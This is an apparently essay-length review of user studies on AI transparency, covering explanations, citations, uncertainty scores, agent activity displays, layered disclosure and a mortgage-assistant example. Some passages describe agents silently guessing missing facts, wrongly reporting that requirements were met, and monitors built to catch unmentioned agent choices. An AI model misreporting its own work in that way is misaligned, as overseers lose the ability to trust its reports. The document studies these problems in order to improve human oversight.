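In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and software corrected for harsh or lenient graders. He randomly assigned 103 learners to see only their final grade, the grade with an explanation of the correction, or both plus their peers' raw grades. Among learners who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust was 3.02 out of 6 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the explanation and 2.77 with the raw grades as well. For learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made no clear difference to their trust.

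The result suggests that a system can explain too little or too much, but the groups were small and Kizilcec measured trust, not decisions. A learner who lost trust after seeing the raw grades may have had good reason to.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people made decisions using the predictions of a simple statistical model. The experiments varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see how the model worked. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely, and seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Better comprehension doesn't guarantee better error detection,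 so a company has to measure both.

One response is progressive disclosure, in which an interface starts simple and reveals detail later. In one pair of studies, users expected a version with continuous, detailed feedback to work better than a simpler one, but changed their minds after trying it. Their comments suggested that the detail distracted them and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about the system. The researchers proposed starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors while people learn. That may suit a low-stakes app, but a bank shouldn't hide possible errors from someone about to make an offer on a house.

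### Explanations, sources and displayed reasoning

Language models write a fluent explanation for almost anything, including their wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI-written answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

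*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. They were split into five groups of 25, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

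The table compares how often people accepted answers with and without each addition.

| Addition | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Sources | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Explanation and sources | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% |
| Full reasoning | Palod and colleagues | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |
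| Summary of reasoning | Palod and colleagues | 60% → 66% | 54% → 51% |
| Argument for the answer | Palod and colleagues | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |

In the first experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept every kind of answer, while sources helped them tell right from wrong. People clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. One such answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million.

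Whether a plain explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm a mistake does. In this experiment, the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. If the same rates applied to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, users would accept about 9.9 more right answers (0.9 × 11) and 0.46 more wrong ones (0.1 × 4.6) per 100 answers. The explanation would then be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about 21 times as bad as doubting a right one. It might be worthwhile for a film recommendation, but not for advice that could lose someone their house, which is far worse than making 21 phone calls to the bank. The rates wouldn't carry over exactly, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

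Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people without informing them. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, as did people who saw arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. With about 200 judgments per group, that 6.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

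Their participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other display. But a different model had written that argument after the answer was produced, and people who saw it accepted more wrong answers than those who saw any other display. A company that chose explanations by how helpful users found them would have picked the worst option in the experiment for catching errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people tended to trust flawed reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion.

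### Why studies of citations disagree

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links make people trust a chatbot's answers more. In the study, 303 people asked any questions they liked and received answers with no links, one link or five links. Links raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions, although relevant links raised it more. Five links raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address.

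Kim and colleagues asked participants to settle a question with a right answer and gave them real, relevant sources. Ding and colleagues asked people only to rate how much they trusted an answer, so participants had little reason to check it. Together, the two experiments suggest that a citation helps people who have a decision to make and a good source to open, while for everyone else it mostly makes the answer look more credible. This added credibility is worrying in chatbots because their citations often don't support the claims they accompany.

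### Uncertainty scores and agent activity

A company can also show how uncertain the model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

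None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and did fewer web searches. Some participants seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but the model produced them itself, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

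Users can miss an AI agent's mistakes even when they can see every step it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The interface listed every step with screenshots, but ten of the twelve finished attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only half of those participants noticed.

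The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and set out the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly compared with 35 of 48 with the old display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. That is a bad sign for a tool meant to help people find mistakes, although the size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors with each display.

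People may also stop looking closely soon after a warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code failed a visible test. In others it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of those they missed.

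Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. This suggests that a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" will do little for an answer the customer reads a week later. A warning is more likely to work if it appears next to the answer it concerns.

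*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that coding tools already show their raw actions and changed files, but that this alone doesn't ensure effective oversight. Developers don't usually read all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything.

The displays that did best gave people something to compare the answer with, such as an outside source, a contradictory figure or a failed test. Explanations, uncertainty scores and lists of completed requirements mostly gave them the system's own account of why the answer was good. This difference helps explain many of the results, though not perfectly, since the arguments for and against also came from a model. It also suggests that the line "Income £48,000, debts £0" would help, because the customer can compare it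 with her own finances, which she knows better than the bank does.

### Dividing information into layers

No single screen can suit both a customer and an investigator. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for business leaders, compares AI documentation to that of a building, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. With layered disclosure, a company applies this idea to a product by deciding what everyone sees, what people can see on request and what it keeps for auditors.

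For the mortgage assistant, the layers could be:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Always on the screen | The income, debts and date behind the figure; a notice that an AI wrote the reply; a button to correct the figures or reach a person |
| Opens on request | The calculation, the policy passage with its date, the name of the model, any fallback, a summary of the bank's instructions to the model, and a request number |
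| Kept for auditors | The full trace, including the text before and after each filter, exact versions, approvals and test results |

The request number connects the layers, so an investigator can use it to find the full trace if the customer complains. The correction button is just as important, because noticing the missing loan doesn't help a customer who can't do anything about it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) warn in *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for Mozilla, that badly designed transparency can create an illusion of control, and that too much transparency leaves people tired and cynical.

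Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, Britain requires its central government departments to publish two tiers of information about some of their software. Tier 1 is a short, plain description of the tool and why the department uses it. Tier 2 explains in more detail who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses and what the risks are.

Departments were slow to comply. The government announced in early 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for them, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. More have appeared since. The number of records doesn't show how many people read them or whether anyone has used one to challenge a decision. Like other documentation, the records also describe a tool in general, not what it did with one person's question.

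Evidence on model cards suggests that few people open the lower layers. In the survey of users, builders and policymakers described earlier, Smith and Luka report that only 32% of the users had ever opened a model card. A company can therefore hide an awkward fact by moving it down a layer, so it needs a rule for what belongs at the top.

### When to interrupt the user

Financial reporting has a useful test for what to disclose, called materiality. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that a fact is material if omitting or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The paper is about company reports, but the test adapts well to chatbots. The product should show a fact without being asked if the fact would change what a reasonable user does next.

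This rule excludes some notices and requires others. If a notice wouldn't change what the user does, it only takes up her attention and makes her more likely to ignore the next one. To apply the rule, a designer has to name the action the notice would prompt.

| Event | What the user might do | When to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Look up a current figure herself | When a question needs current facts and the assistant answered without searching; otherwise links are enough |
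| Fallback | Wait and ask again, or check the work more carefully | When a weaker model took over a difficult task; otherwise a small label with the model's name is enough |
| Safeguard | Retype what a filter removed, or use another tool | When it changed her words or weakened the answer |
| Changed model | Repeat earlier tests | When she relies on results from the old version; otherwise a dated list of changes is enough |
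| Truncated document | Upload the missing part separately | Almost always, naming the pages that the model didn't receive |

A truncated document is the easiest case for users to understand and act on. If someone uploads a 60-page contract and the model receives only the first 40 pages, the summary may omit a crucial clause and still read well. Almost anyone would want to know that pages were missing, and they could fix the problem in a minute.

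Safeguards are harder to disclose because a notice can help people get around them, as with Claude Fable 5. In the mortgage case, though, there was nothing to protect. A notice saying "We removed an amount from your message. Was it a debt?" would have prompted the customer to enter her loan again, and she would have seen £199,800.

How much a product should interrupt also depends on the user. A changed model matters to a lawyer who tested last month's version on 50 contracts, but probably not to someone asking for a recipe. Agents make many small decisions, so the product also has to choose which ones to raise with the user. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people liked the agent asking them questions, but the researchers expect that asking about every decision would overburden users. An agent could make the guess about the child's ticket price and list it beside the total, since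 a parent would probably want to check it.

A serious weakness of the rule is that the company decides what a reasonable user would do. For example, it may prefer not to mention that a cheaper model answered if customers might leave as a result. Some facts also matter in total even though they wouldn't change any user's next step. If a substitute model produced 10% of answers, the company should say so in a public report, even if no user needed a notice at the time.

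Testing would reduce the first problem. The bank could give volunteers made-up finances, leave a debt out of half of the calculations and compare how many people notice the error on two versions of the screen. With about 100 faulty answers per version, each seen by a different person, the bank would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of people who notice. It should also count how many people reject correct figures, because a screen that made people reject every figure would not help them tell which ones were wrong, even though they would catch every error.

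### When explanations replace disclosure

Some European legal and accountability scholars object to this emphasis on what users can understand. They distinguish between disclosure, in which outsiders examine the original records, and communication, in which an organisation gives its own account of records that outsiders can't see. The organisation chooses what to include in that account, and outsiders can't check whether it is accurate. If the law accepts such an account as transparency, the organisation has less reason to open its records, so an explanation can help keep a system secret.

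The European Central Bank resisted giving access to raw information, arguing that transparency means structuring information so that the public can understand it. Scholars who cite this case accept that raw records are harder to read, but argue that citizens don't have to read them personally, because journalists, researchers and campaign groups can read them and raise the alarm.

This is a strong objection, partly because the experiments above can't test it. They measure whether one person makes a better decision with a particular screen, so they would not detect the benefit of a record that most people ignore but a journalist reads. Few chatbot users would open Grok's published prompts, for example, but the programmers who did so in July 2025 could compare them with xAI's account of what had gone wrong.

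One could reply that companies should generate summaries from records that auditors can inspect. This works well for the line about income and debts, because ordinary software can copy both figures into it from the request sent to the calculator, without a language model. An auditor can then take 100 of these lines, compare them with the traces and publish the number that don't match.

The reply works only if the summary comes from a record of events. In the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, the marks beside the requirements were based on the agent's own description of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display marked it as met, and an auditor comparing the display with the agent's report would have found no discrepancy. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a more promising approach, a test of whether monitoring programs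 can find important choices that an agent didn't mention and point to the evidence for them. A user or auditor could then check that evidence directly. But monitoring programs can miss things too, so they would need their own tests.

Even a summary that matches its record can mislead by omission. The bank chooses which fields appear on the screen, and if only its auditor can see the rest, the public still has to trust them both. Auditable summaries therefore address the objection's concern about accuracy but not its concern about secrecy.

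The bank could deal with both problems by publishing its rules for what appears on the screen and giving each customer a copy of her own record on request, with any security details removed and the gaps marked. Most customers would never ask, but anyone who did could take the record to an adviser or a journalist without waiting for an auditor to pick her case.
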